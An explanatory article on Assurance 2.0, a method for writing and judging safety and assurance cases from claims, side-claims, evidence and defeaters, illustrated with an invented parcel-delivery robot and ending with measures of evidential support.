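# Assurance 2.0: assurance cases built from claims, evidence and defeaters

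## What an assurance case is and why a stricter version was proposed

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated critical property, such as security or reliability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way of writing and judging assurance cases. Robin Bloomfield, of the London consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International in California, have been developing it since 2020.

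Before a reactor, aircraft or driverless vehicle has much of an operating record, regulators must decide whether it may operate, and testing alone cannot settle the question. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the arithmetic for airliners. Certification rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. That life is between 100 million and a billion flights, so the critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion per hour. If a system has run for n hours without failing and its testers know nothing else about it, the best prediction is that it has about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. Testers would therefore need about a billion failure-free hours, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

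Regulators still certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. They can do so because the way an aircraft was designed, built and checked gives grounds for thinking that few or no critical faults remain. People can disagree about what form those grounds should take and who should choose them.

### Standards and argued cases

The older approach is compliance with a rule or standard. Many early rules were written to prevent a repeat of a particular accident. After a broken pumping engine blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery in 1862 and 204 miners suffocated, British law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Modern standards leave more of the design to the developer but list the reviews, tests and documents required. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby (2015), in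 *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accepts that this works, noting that investigators had traced some serious aircraft incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. But he argues that nobody really knows why it works, because the guidelines give no explicit rationale for their methods. A developer who prefers a newer technique must therefore justify it without a stated rationale to compare it with.

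*Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists further faults of prescriptive regulation. A firm meets its legal duty by carrying out the required actions, so if an accident follows, the blame falls on the rules and those who wrote them. Rules are also based on past experience, which may be a poor or even dangerous guide when an industry's technology is changing. And because they reflect best practice at the time they were written, they can eventually prevent a firm from adopting better practice.

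With an assurance case, the developer chooses the analyses and evidence, and must then argue that they are enough. A case written for one system may have no reviewers beyond its authors and the regulator, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a shared standard. Rushby called this limited review his largest concern, and recommended that developers build most cases from templates that the wider community has already examined.

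The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for design after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens proposed that those who create risks in any industry should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 was based on those ideas, but the offshore oil industry stayed under an older permit system. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a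 decade of the change, although that figure does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes the industry made after the disaster.

In *Assurance Cases*, a talk to a working group on dependable computing, Stroud (2026) traces the original concept to the Cullen report. The nuclear practice is about thirty years older, so the report seems to have spread the idea rather than started it. Most regulated sectors in the UK now use safety cases. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, the requirement was extended to higher-risk residential buildings, which must now have what Stroud describes as effectively a system safety case.

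### Claims, arguments and evidence

The early nuclear cases were prose narratives, and engineers had no good way to fit software into them. This became a problem in the late 1970s, when the UK was considering an American reactor design whose safety-critical shutdown system relied on software. Their solution was to require an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals. Bloomfield worked on this problem for the state electricity company, on what became the Sizewell B reactor, and later co-founded Adelard to apply the results.

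Arguments in prose were still hard to review. Three researchers at the University of York reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate industrial safety cases to identify the argument. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 model of argument provided part of the remedy. Its three main parts are a claim, the evidence for it, and a "warrant" that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. During the 1990s, Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and the York researchers developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), both of which show this kind of structure in diagrams.

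A small example, adapted from Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, has this shape, with each item resting on what stands indented below it:

- Claim: the software is correct.
  - Argument: the software is correct if the testing was adequate and the tested version is the deployed version.
    - Subclaim: the testing was adequate.
      - Argument: these results, from tests chosen in this way and with this coverage, amount to adequate testing.
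        - Evidence: the test results.
        - Evidence: a description of how the testers selected the tests and how much of the software they covered.
    - Evidence: version-management records showing that the deployed software is the tested software.

The statement at the top of such a tree is called the top claim. In a real case the tree is very large, and each entry refers to documents that may be many pages long.

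CAE and GSN would draw this tree with different shapes and opposite arrow directions, but these differences are minor compared with the one in the middle layer. In CAE, the argument entry has to justify the step, often at length. The corresponding entry in GSN, the "strategy", describes how the author has divided up the goal, for instance hazard by hazard. Authors often leave it out and connect goals directly to subgoals.

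Before Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 together, they held different views of Toulmin. Bloomfield and Bishop saw CAE as close to him in spirit, arguing that context and assumptions are rich and that reasoning seldom reduces to a flow chart or a logic network. Rushby thought Toulmin's influence was unfortunate. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on their premises, and he gave up the separation of reasoning from subject matter that lets a logician check an argument's form without knowing what it is about. Assurance 2.0 draws on both views by requiring a written justification for every step and requiring the tree as a whole to hold as a logical proof.

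### The complaints in the Manifesto

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the new approach in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto*, a paper from April 2020, revised in January 2021. They accepted that existing cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well, but they had several complaints.

One reason for proposing a stricter version was that arguments in assurance cases were free-form. Authors could justify a claim with any kind of step, which left them "bewildered by choice" and gave reviewers no fixed expectations. Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of step.

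The second and more fundamental complaint is that most steps in existing cases were inductive, meaning that the subclaims strongly support the parent claim but could all be true while it is false. In the example above, without the version records, adequate testing would still suggest that the deployed software is correct, but somebody might have installed a different version. Even with the records, the step assumes that adequate testing is enough for correctness, and a real case would have to argue for that too. In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the subclaims are. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if subclaims only suggest their parent claim, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Some writers on safety reply that the world is too complex and uncertain for deductive assurance arguments. Rushby rejects this outright. In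 his scheme, all the uncertainty lies in judging the evidence, where people can weigh it, and none lies in the reasoning built on that evidence.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, is an obvious risk for a team building a case in favour of its own system. The Nimrod Review of 2009, into the loss of a British military aircraft, had already warned that a top goal can drive an argument towards an assumed conclusion. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but the Manifesto notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. It aims to counter the bias at every step of writing.

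They also thought assurance was too slow. Engineers tended to treat it as an extra step after the "real work" of design, and so as something that held back innovation. Bloomfield (2021) added in *Assurance 2.0*, a conference talk on the Manifesto, that cases are slow to change once written, while developers release new versions faster and use a wider range of suppliers.

Finally, Bloomfield and Rushby had seen assurance cases "floundering" when applied to security and to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They reported this from their own work and did not document particular failures. Their concern with machine learning is also a little at odds with the method as they later described it. In a 2024 paper, they wrote that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they presumed developers who consciously apply rational design principles.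 Few developers of machine-learning systems could claim such understanding of a trained model, and the paper leaves AI to other publications.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed more rigor to fix these problems, and they maintain that it "enables straightforwardness" rather than slowing assurance further. Authors have only five kinds of step to choose from, so they have fewer decisions to make. The requirement that steps be deductive then determines what each one needs. For example, someone who argues safety hazard by hazard must also show that the list of hazards is complete. Reviewers also get a definite test to apply. Rushby had observed earlier that inductive steps have no clear test, which tempts authors to add supporting material "just in case". A stricter case could therefore plausibly be shorter. The evidence for this was thin in 2020, when the Manifesto reported some success in training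 engineers and managers and in research projects with regulators and industry, but left proper evaluation for later.

### Indefeasibility

An author who has to answer doubts needs to know when to stop. Assurance 2.0 takes its stopping rule from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The traditional analysis, which goes back to Plato, defines knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases that fit this definition but do not seem to be knowledge. Rushby uses an older example of the same kind, from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. A safety engineer would say that she should have considered whether the clock was working.

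Several philosophers tried to save the analysis by demanding more of the justification. *Defeasibility and Gettierization*, a later philosophical paper, cites Lehrer in 1965, Lehrer and Paxson in 1969 and Klein in 1971 among the key references. On their approach, a justified belief must have no defeaters, where a defeater is a claim that would leave the belief unjustified if one came to accept it. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice. But a defeater can itself be defeated. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother claims that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her claim would defeat our belief, but she has dementia and there is no twin, so her claim is defeated in turn. The rule therefore has to become "no undefeated defeaters", which seems to lead to an endless regress.

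The philosophers want to define knowledge, which requires truth, but engineers can reach at best a well-justified belief, so Rushby keeps only the philosophers' standard of justification. By that standard, a case is indefeasible when no new information would make its readers withdraw their belief in it or, "more realistically", when they cannot imagine any that would.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* separates defeaters that lie outside a person's perspective, as the stopped clock does for Alice, from those that are part of what the person already believes or experiences. No assessor can rule out every defeater of the first kind, so in practice the verdict depends on how hard people have looked for them. Under the Manifesto, a justification can be indefeasible even if doubts remain, as long as the people responsible know about them, have examined them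 and have made a conscious decision about them.

Rushby considers the objection that looking for every possible defeater could be expensive, produce bloated arguments or encourage reviewers to raise trivial points. He replies that a nearly finished case already records why most objections fail, so its authors can dismiss new ones quickly. A harder objection is that nobody can know they have thought of everything. Rushby responds by treating completeness as a claim that needs evidence. If a case depends on a complete list of hazards, its authors must show which method of hazard analysis they used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked in the past. This makes the doubt explicit but doesn't remove it. Rushby attributes the Fukushima meltdown to an inappropriate assessment of hazards, and the criterion would have helped there only if a reviewer had challenged that assessment.

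The more recent *Understanding* (2026) maps Assurance 2.0 onto a different theory in epistemology, Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge, in which a model that is not strictly true can still further understanding. An engineer's simplified model of a system is one example. The mapping places such simplifications in a case's assumptions and in the ways it divides up claims. The paper concedes that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly.

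Because indefeasibility is so demanding, Bloomfield and Rushby examine a case from four perspectives, which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) summarises in two pages. Logical assessment checks that the argument is valid and that its steps and evidence deserve acceptance. Probabilistic assessment estimates how much confidence the case supports; Bloomfield and Rushby consider the available methods fairly weak and value them mainly for matching effort to risk. In dialectical examination, people challenge the case with defeaters to counter complacency and confirmation bias. To assess residual risk, the fourth perspective, assessors consider how many doubts remain and how much harm they could do, and the developers must eliminate all but the negligible risks. In a 2021 talk, Bloomfield had counted three perspectives, treating the logical and the probabilistic as one, and he did not think that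 confidence in a case could be reduced to any single assessment.

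## How the argument is built from claims

Bloomfield and Rushby permit five kinds of argument step, which they call blocks: concretion, substitution, decomposition, calculation and evidence incorporation. Bloomfield and Netkachova derived the blocks by studying the structure of real cases (*Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, 2014), so the blocks mostly codify steps that engineers were already using.

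Besides its subclaims or evidence, a block generally has a side-claim. This is an extra claim giving the conditions under which the subclaims really do entail the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the relationship as

side-claim ⊃ (subclaims ⊃ parent claim)

where ⊃ means "implies" and "subclaims" stands for all of them together. With ∧ for "and", this is logically equivalent to

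(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim

Logically, a side-claim has the same standing as any subclaim, and if it is false, the parent claim may be false too. Authors keep it separate because the subclaims supply the content of the argument, while the side-claim concerns whether they are enough to support the parent claim.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented robot that carries parcels along the paths of a business park. When its laser scanner detects a person ahead, an emergency-stop function applies the brakes. The table follows one branch of the robot's safety case from the top claim down to test results. When a subclaim is in italics, the next row develops it.

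| Block | Parent claim | Subclaims or evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | The robot is safe to operate on this site. | *On the site's paths, in daylight and at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot injures nobody.* | On this site "safe" means free from injury to people, and the robot runs only in these conditions. |
| Decomposition | On the site's paths, in daylight and at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot injures nobody. | *While it has power, the robot stops before it hits anyone who comes into view at least 3 metres ahead.* Nothing beside the paths can hide a person until the robot is closer than that. If the battery overheats, the robot disconnects it before it catches fire. If the power fails, spring-loaded brakes stop the robot just as quickly. | These four claims deal with every hazard, singly and in combination. |
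| Calculation | While it has power, the robot stops before it hits anyone who comes into view at least 3 metres ahead. | The scanner immediately detects anyone in view within 3 metres. *The controller engages the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detection.* The brakes then slow the robot by at least 1.5 metres per second every second. | The brakes act at full strength at once, and nobody approaches the robot faster than 1.5 metres per second. |
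| Substitution | The controller engages the brakes within 0.2 seconds of detection. | *The stop software sends the brake command within 0.15 seconds of detection.* | The brakes engage within 0.05 seconds of the command, and nothing else adds a delay. |
| Substitution | The stop software sends the brake command within 0.15 seconds of detection. | *In 2,000 bench trials, the software sent the command within 0.15 seconds every time.* | The trials covered every condition that affects the delay, and the tested software is the deployed software. |
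| Evidence incorporation | In 2,000 bench trials, the software sent the command within 0.15 seconds every time. | The log of the trials. | The bench clock was accurate and the log is complete. |

A finished case would also need support for the other subclaims and for every side-claim. Authors can support a side-claim with its own argument, move it to a separate subcase, or mark it as an assumption.

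### The five blocks

Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. In Rushby's examples, "safe" becomes figures for the probability of various kinds of loss, and "secure" becomes "secure against these specific threats". The side-claim must establish that the precise claim covers everything people meant by the vague one. The usual danger is that the precise claim leaves something out. A system that resists every listed threat may still be vulnerable to an unlisted one, and the invented robot could run over a dog without violating its precise claim.

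Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. In general, the argument is that property A of model P ensures property B of model Q, and usually either the property or the model stays the same. A "model" here is any description of the system, from its requirements down to its code. The side-claim must establish that the two match in every respect that matters. Makers of medical devices argue this way under an American procedure called 510(k), which requires them to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to another. Engineers also use substitution to argue that a property still holds after an upgrade. The step fails when a difference that looked harmless turns out to matter. If somebody later fitted the robot with a slower link between the software and the brakes, the claim about the controller would become false even though the claim about the software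 was still true.

Decomposition divides a claim into parts by splitting the system into components or functions, its operation into modes or phases, or the property itself into narrower properties, as when security becomes confidentiality, integrity and availability. The side-claim must establish that the division is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole. Some properties do carry over. For example, if no component of a program generates a runtime exception, then neither does the program. Safety often doesn't carry over, and Rushby points out that nobody can show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Sometimes each part needs a different subclaim. For example, a system can meet a limit of 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the mechanism joining them adds at most 1.

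Decomposition over hazards is one of the most common ways to argue for safety, and it shows why the side-claim is necessary. Suppose the robot's developers had listed only two hazards, collision and battery fire, and had shown that the robot brakes for people it sees in time and disconnects an overheating battery. Both subclaims could be true and somebody could still get hurt. A person might step out from behind a parked van one metre ahead, a hazard missing from the list. Or the battery might overheat just as someone crosses the path. Disconnecting it would prevent the fire but also cut the power to the brakes, so the response to one hazard would defeat the response to the other. The parent claim therefore follows from the two subclaims only with the side-claim that the list contains every hazard and that the subclaims deal with the hazards both individually and in combination. In the example,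 the developers dealt with these two problems by adding the claims about hiding places and spring-loaded brakes, but the side-claim must then hold for the longer list.

The developers would have to support this side-claim with evidence about their hazard analysis. By contrast, an example argument in the community standard for GSN covers "each identified hazard" and rests on the assumption that "All hazards have been identified". In AI, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because none of the identified kinds of risk is unacceptable, and adds a side-claim that the breakdown is comprehensive.

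Calculation derives the parent claim from values in the subclaims. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.3 metres before its brakes engage. It then takes one second and another 0.75 metres to stop, for a total of 1.05 metres in 1.2 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time. Together they cover 2.85 metres, just under the 3 metres available. The side-claim must establish that the formula fits the real situation. This is where a calculation is most likely to go wrong, since anyone can recheck the arithmetic. A jogger at 3 metres per second would cover 3.6 metres in 1.2 seconds, and so would reach the robot before it stopped.

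Evidence incorporation connects the argument to observations of the world. Its parent claim should describe only what somebody measured. A substitution step above it then leads from this measured claim to a useful one about the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example, the measured claim is that tests based on the requirements achieved MC/DC coverage, a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code. An author who went directly from the robot's test log to "the software always sends the command in time" would skip the question of whether the trials were representative. How much the evidence supports the useful claim is a matter of judgement, for which Assurance 2.0 has its own measures.

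### The usual shape of a case

These blocks tend to appear in a regular order. Concretion comes near the top, where claims are general. Substitutions then lead from claims about high-level descriptions of the system to claims about more detailed descriptions, and evidence supports the lowest claims. An author may divide the argument by decomposition or calculation at any level, and the pattern can repeat inside a subcase.

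The order reflects a gap between what engineers can observe and what they want to know. For example, they can measure the percentage of objects that a car's vision system identifies in a test, but not whether the car is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe closing this gap as a central task of the case. The intermediate models generally follow the stages of design, so a full case for the robot's stop function might go through its requirements, specification, source code and executable code.

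A decomposition is the easiest step to repair because authors can add a subclaim, whereas a substitution or concretion takes only one. Suppose a reviewer finds that the robot's brake command is late whenever its parcel-tracking program is running. The developers could add a claim that tracking never runs while the robot moves, and join it to the existing argument below the faulty step. Or they could weaken the existing argument's conclusion to say that braking is prompt when tracking is off, and combine it with the new claim one level higher. The second method leaves the original argument almost untouched. Until they choose a repair, they can mark the doubtful step with a defeater.

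### Valid and sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby borrow two terms from logic for judging the finished tree. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the claims mean. Because Assurance 2.0 uses such simple logic, checking validity means checking the tree's structure. The tree must be connected and have a single top claim, its branches must end in evidence or marked assumptions, and each step must establish exactly the claim that the step above it uses. If one engineer showed that the robot brakes within 0.2 seconds of the command, while another relied on it braking within 0.2 seconds of detection, the argument would be invalid. Software largely prevents this by storing one copy of the claim and linking both steps to it.

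An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Rushby shows how a valid argument can be unsound by varying the classical syllogism about Socrates. "All men are blue-eyed; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is blue-eyed" has a false general rule, like a faulty reasoning step in a case. "All men are mortal; Spiderman is a man; therefore Spiderman is mortal" has a false factual premise, like faulty evidence. The international standard on assurance, quoted in Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), also requires a sound argument to have true premises. Engineers cannot be certain that premises are true, so Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask that people judge each premise to be justified well enough to accept.

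This weakens the comparison with mathematical proof, where the rules of logic guarantee that each line follows from earlier ones. In an assurance case, the statement that the subclaims entail the parent claim is itself a premise, which reviewers accept because they find its written justification convincing. Logic guarantees only that the top claim follows if every step is accepted.

### Theories and templates

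A written justification can be long. For example, justifying the use of MC/DC coverage to support a claim about unreachable code requires explaining how the method works, what can go wrong with it and what it can show. Assurance 2.0 puts this material in a theory that specialists develop and review separately, and the argument cites the theory. The theory is still part of the assurance case, but its internal details don't appear in the tree. The argument has to establish only that the theory is credible, suits the system and has been applied correctly.

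Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from *Understanding Assurance Cases*, a NASA tutorial by Holloway (2020). Jon, a teenager, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway builds the case on four claims: Tim has met all the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that is likely to make him drive worse than usual.

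The four claims seem reasonable, but justifying the choice of these four and showing that they are enough would take statistics and research on young drivers. That material would overwhelm the argument, and the father is unlikely to be an expert in it. Bloomfield and Rushby would have specialists write a "theory of driving safety by young men" that sets out which observable facts about a driver justify calling him safe. The father's case would then need one substitution step, with side-claims that the theory is credible and applies to Tim. The theory might well include the same four facts, but researchers could revise it as they learned more, and other parents could use it. Holloway chose the example to explain assurance cases, and was not recommending that authors put everything in the argument.

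The invented robot's test results would also need a theory of how to choose timing trials that cover every condition affecting the delay. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is similar to *Safety case template for frontier AI* in this respect. It works through a case about cyber misuse in which a side-claim refers to an external theory to justify the move from a measured claim to a useful one. Specialists still have to develop the cited theory, and the case is only as good as their work.

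Some theories come with a template, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks to fill in. One theory concerns requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from the aerospace company Honeywell. The theory's template has the top claim "requirements for x are correct", and an author replaces x with the name of a system. A precondition limits the template to systems whose requirements are written in CLEAR.

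Bloomfield and Rushby compare their templates to subroutines in programming, and other people's to macros. A macro is shorthand that a computer replaces with a block of code, which becomes an ordinary part of the program. A subroutine is a separate unit that the program calls when needed. With other approaches, they argue, the author copies in a piece of diagram and must then justify it along with everything else, whereas their own templates include the justifications. If specialists have already approved the theory, reviewers don't need to re-examine its steps, but they do check that it suits this system, that its side-claims hold here and that the evidence is strong enough. In a later summary, Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors either to expand a template in place, like a macro, or to refer to it, like a subroutine, so the layout of the diagram matters less than whether the template comes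 with its reviewed justification.

Templates also allow software to assemble parts of a case automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. This would address Rushby's earlier worry that too few people review each case, but a mistake in a popular theory could affect every case that cited it.

### The demand for deductive steps

Natural Language Deductivism means reading an ordinary-language argument as a deductive proof. Unlike in mathematics, the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is no more certain than they are. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term in 1987 as a criticism, arguing that this style does not adequately represent the informal arguments people use in debate. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride" because they are describing assurance cases, which are structured documents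 that must withstand every credible objection, and not informal argument in general.

There is a serious argument that safety cases cannot work this way, and Rushby (2016) himself listed the reasons in a workshop talk. Faults and events occur at random, engineers have incomplete knowledge of the world and even of their own system, their methods and tools may rest on unexamined assumptions, and their reasoning may be flawed. Engineers therefore cannot expect an assurance case to prove its claim.

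A deeper version of the objection comes from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, but only if no rigid casing holds it and nobody is hammering one end flat. The list of such provisos has no clear end, so Hempel concluded that the law is never strictly deductive. Other philosophers reject his conclusion. On this objection, the robot's prompt software means prompt braking unless a connector is wet, a cable is loose, and so on indefinitely. If scientific laws need open-ended provisos, a step in a safety case surely does too.

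Rushby answers with an argument about what an inductive step leaves out. Suppose the subclaims p₁ to pₙ merely suggest the claim c. If the step is any good, there must be some missing claim a that would complete it:

(a ∧ p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) ⊃ c

If nobody can imagine such a claim, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows what it is, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the author knows nothing about it, nobody can estimate how much doubt its absence creates. A reviewer who sees the step labelled "inductive" then knows that there is a gap, but not where it is or how large. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an anonymous doubt, and want authors to remove or at least identify it.

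Rushby adds that deductive steps let reviewers assess a large case one step at a time. If a step is inductive, either the gap is insignificant and the step could have been called deductive, or something elsewhere in the case must make up for the gap and the reviewer has to look for it. He also argues that deductive steps help psychologically, because they give reviewers something definite to attack. Whoever writes one lists the provisos and declares that "this is where we make our stand", whereas whoever writes an inductive step admits that there may be other provisos. Rushby concedes that this is hubris as philosophy, but thinks it leads to better reviews.

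This is a good argument for naming doubts, but naming them doesn't reduce them. The robot's decomposition is deductive because of the side-claim that its developers have dealt with every hazard. The developers can support that side-claim only with evidence about how they searched, and even good evidence of this kind doesn't entail that they found every hazard. Rushby accepts this and regards the case as a whole as inductive. If the developers have missed a hazard, the decomposition will still look deductive, but the top claim may be false.

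His objection to estimating doubt also applies to his own solution. He argues that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step because nobody knows what is missing, but nobody knows which hazards are missing from a list either. If the track record of a hazard-analysis method can justify some confidence in the list, a similar record could justify some confidence in an inductive step. The advantage of the deductive form is practical, because it states the doubt explicitly at a specific point in the tree and requires somebody to provide evidence about it.

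An author can also satisfy the rule without doing any of that work, because adding a side-claim that nothing else matters makes any step deductive. In the Manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a temporary "something missing here" side-claim, so that engineers can continue with an unfinished case while the unsupported side-claim serves as a reminder of the gap. The rule is therefore only as strict as reviewers are in demanding support for side-claims. Published examples don't always show side-claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits them for conciseness, with a note that a real application would have to supply and justify them.

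Bloomfield and Rushby have not been entirely consistent about how strictly deductive an argument must be. In the Manifesto, they asked for reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In a 2024 paper, they held that a non-deductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, which rules out legitimate inductive steps. Yet in their summary from the same year, they told authors to flag inductive steps and take special care over them, for example by using the measures that Assurance 2.0 applies to evidence. In 2026, Stroud, who works at Bloomfield's firm, presented the five blocks as supporting both deductive and inductive reasoning.

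## How evidence is weighed

Assurance 2.0 keeps uncertainty out of the reasoning steps as far as it can, so most of the doubt is about the evidence. People have to judge whether a set of test results is good enough to establish a claim, because logic cannot settle this. Once they accept the evidence, they treat the claim as simply true in the rest of the argument. To guide this judgement, Assurance 2.0 has rules for preparing evidence and arithmetic, borrowed from the philosophy of science, for estimating how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

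### Assembling the evidence

Test results are only data until somebody connects them to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call the preparatory work "evidence assembly". Much of it consists of binding the results to their provenance, the information that explains how they came about. For a test campaign, this includes the test oracle (how testers decide whether each outcome is correct), the methods for generating tests and measuring coverage, the platform, and the versions of the requirements and the software. After reviewing the package, the team can seal it with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the files.

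Evidence assembly also combines many small results into one. For example, the DO-178C aviation guidelines include the objective "software load control is established", which they define as loading the executable code and any parameter data files with appropriate safeguards. Meeting this single objective therefore requires somebody to check every file. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine such results outside the argument, using tools made for each kind of evidence. If testers rerun a few tests, the tool updates the overall result and the argument continues to cite it. Combining the results inside the argument would add questions, such as whether every requirement has a test, to a tree that is already hard to read.

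### From measured claims to useful claims

The evidence supports a measured claim, and a substitution step then leads from that claim to a useful one. MC/DC test coverage is an example of why authors should keep the two claims separate.

MC/DC stands for "modified condition/decision coverage". A decision is a point where a program chooses what to do, and its conditions are the true-or-false statements on which the choice depends. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the invented parcel robot brakes if a person is ahead and the robot is moving. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false, would produce both outcomes but wouldn't show that each condition matters.

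When tests based on the requirements achieve MC/DC coverage, Bloomfield and Rushby take this to support the useful claims that the software has no unreachable code (code that can never run) and no unintended functions. The coverage figure alone supports the claim about unreachable code much better than the claim about unintended functions. If the tests exercised all the code, all of it is reachable, however the testers chose the tests. But if the testers read the code and wrote whatever tests would raise the figure, they would have exercised any unintended functions too. Code that no requirement calls for tends to show up as a gap in coverage only when the tests come from the requirements, so the measured claim has to include where the tests came from. Neither useful claim shows that the software is correct, because the requirements may be wrong.

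Bloomfield and Rushby also use a problem from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked its Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system, 1.11 in the engines and 1.8 elsewhere. Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most holes per square foot, so it seemed the best place for armour.

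That conclusion is a useful claim, and the evidence should first support a measured one. The data came only from planes that had survived, so the correct measured claim is that planes can survive more damage to the fuselage than to the other named parts. A claim that the fuselage has the heaviest damage would not match the useful claim, which is about survival, and this mismatch leads to the question of which planes were examined. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, and advised putting armour where there were no bullet holes. His inference also needs the premise that enemy fire hit all parts of the planes about equally, which would be a side-claim in an Assurance 2.0 case. If bullets rarely hit engines, that could explain the low figure for engine damage.

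### Why a probable claim can have weak evidence

The probability of the useful claim C given the evidence E, written P(C given E), is subjective, meaning that it measures somebody's degree of belief. It may have been just as high without the evidence. Suppose the robot's engineers were already 95% sure that its stop software was prompt, because ten earlier robots had used it without trouble. They watch it work once and are now 95.1% sure. P(C given E) is high, but the demonstration contributed almost nothing to it. A case that cites only the demonstration leaves out the engineers' real reason for confidence.

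Philosophers distinguish the firmness of a belief from the relevance of evidence to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who tests positive for a very rare disease. The patient is still probably healthy, even though the result is evidence of disease. Confirmation theory, the philosophical study of how evidence supports hypotheses, has produced many measures of relevance.

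In the Manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to a test oracle. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then, and the validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed ones. Although the claim seems probable given this evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further evidence about the oracle and the requirements, the measure of support is zero and the evidence is worthless.

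Giving this evidence no weight seems too harsh. If an observation would count against a claim, the idea of relevance implies that its absence must count at least slightly in favour. If the oracle had failed on the previous version, whose requirements were mostly the same, engineers would surely have trusted it less. Its success must therefore count somewhat in its favour, though perhaps much less than it first appeared.

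### Four measures of support

Suppose C is the claim that the robot's stop software always sends the brake command in time, and E is its success in the 2,000 bench trials. The assessors begin undecided, with P(C) = 0.5. They think prompt software would pass the trials with probability 0.95, since a fault in the test equipment might spoil them, and that software with a timing fault would pass with probability 0.2. The overall probability of a pass is then

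P(E) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575

and by Bayes' theorem

P(C given E) = (0.5 × 0.95) / 0.575 ≈ 0.83

The table applies four measures to this example, using base-10 logarithms. For each measure, zero means the evidence is irrelevant and a negative value means it counts against the claim.

| Measure | Formula | What the assessor has to judge | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes (1921) | log [P(C given E) / P(C)] | How probable the claim is with the evidence, and how probable it was without it | 0.22 |
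| Eells (1982) | P(C given E) − P(C) | The same two probabilities, compared by subtraction | 0.33 |
| Good (from wartime work with Turing) | log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)] | How likely this evidence would be if the claim were true, and if it were false | 0.68 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952) | [P(E given C) − P(E given not C)] / [P(E given C) + P(E given not C)] | The same two likelihoods as for Good | 0.65 |

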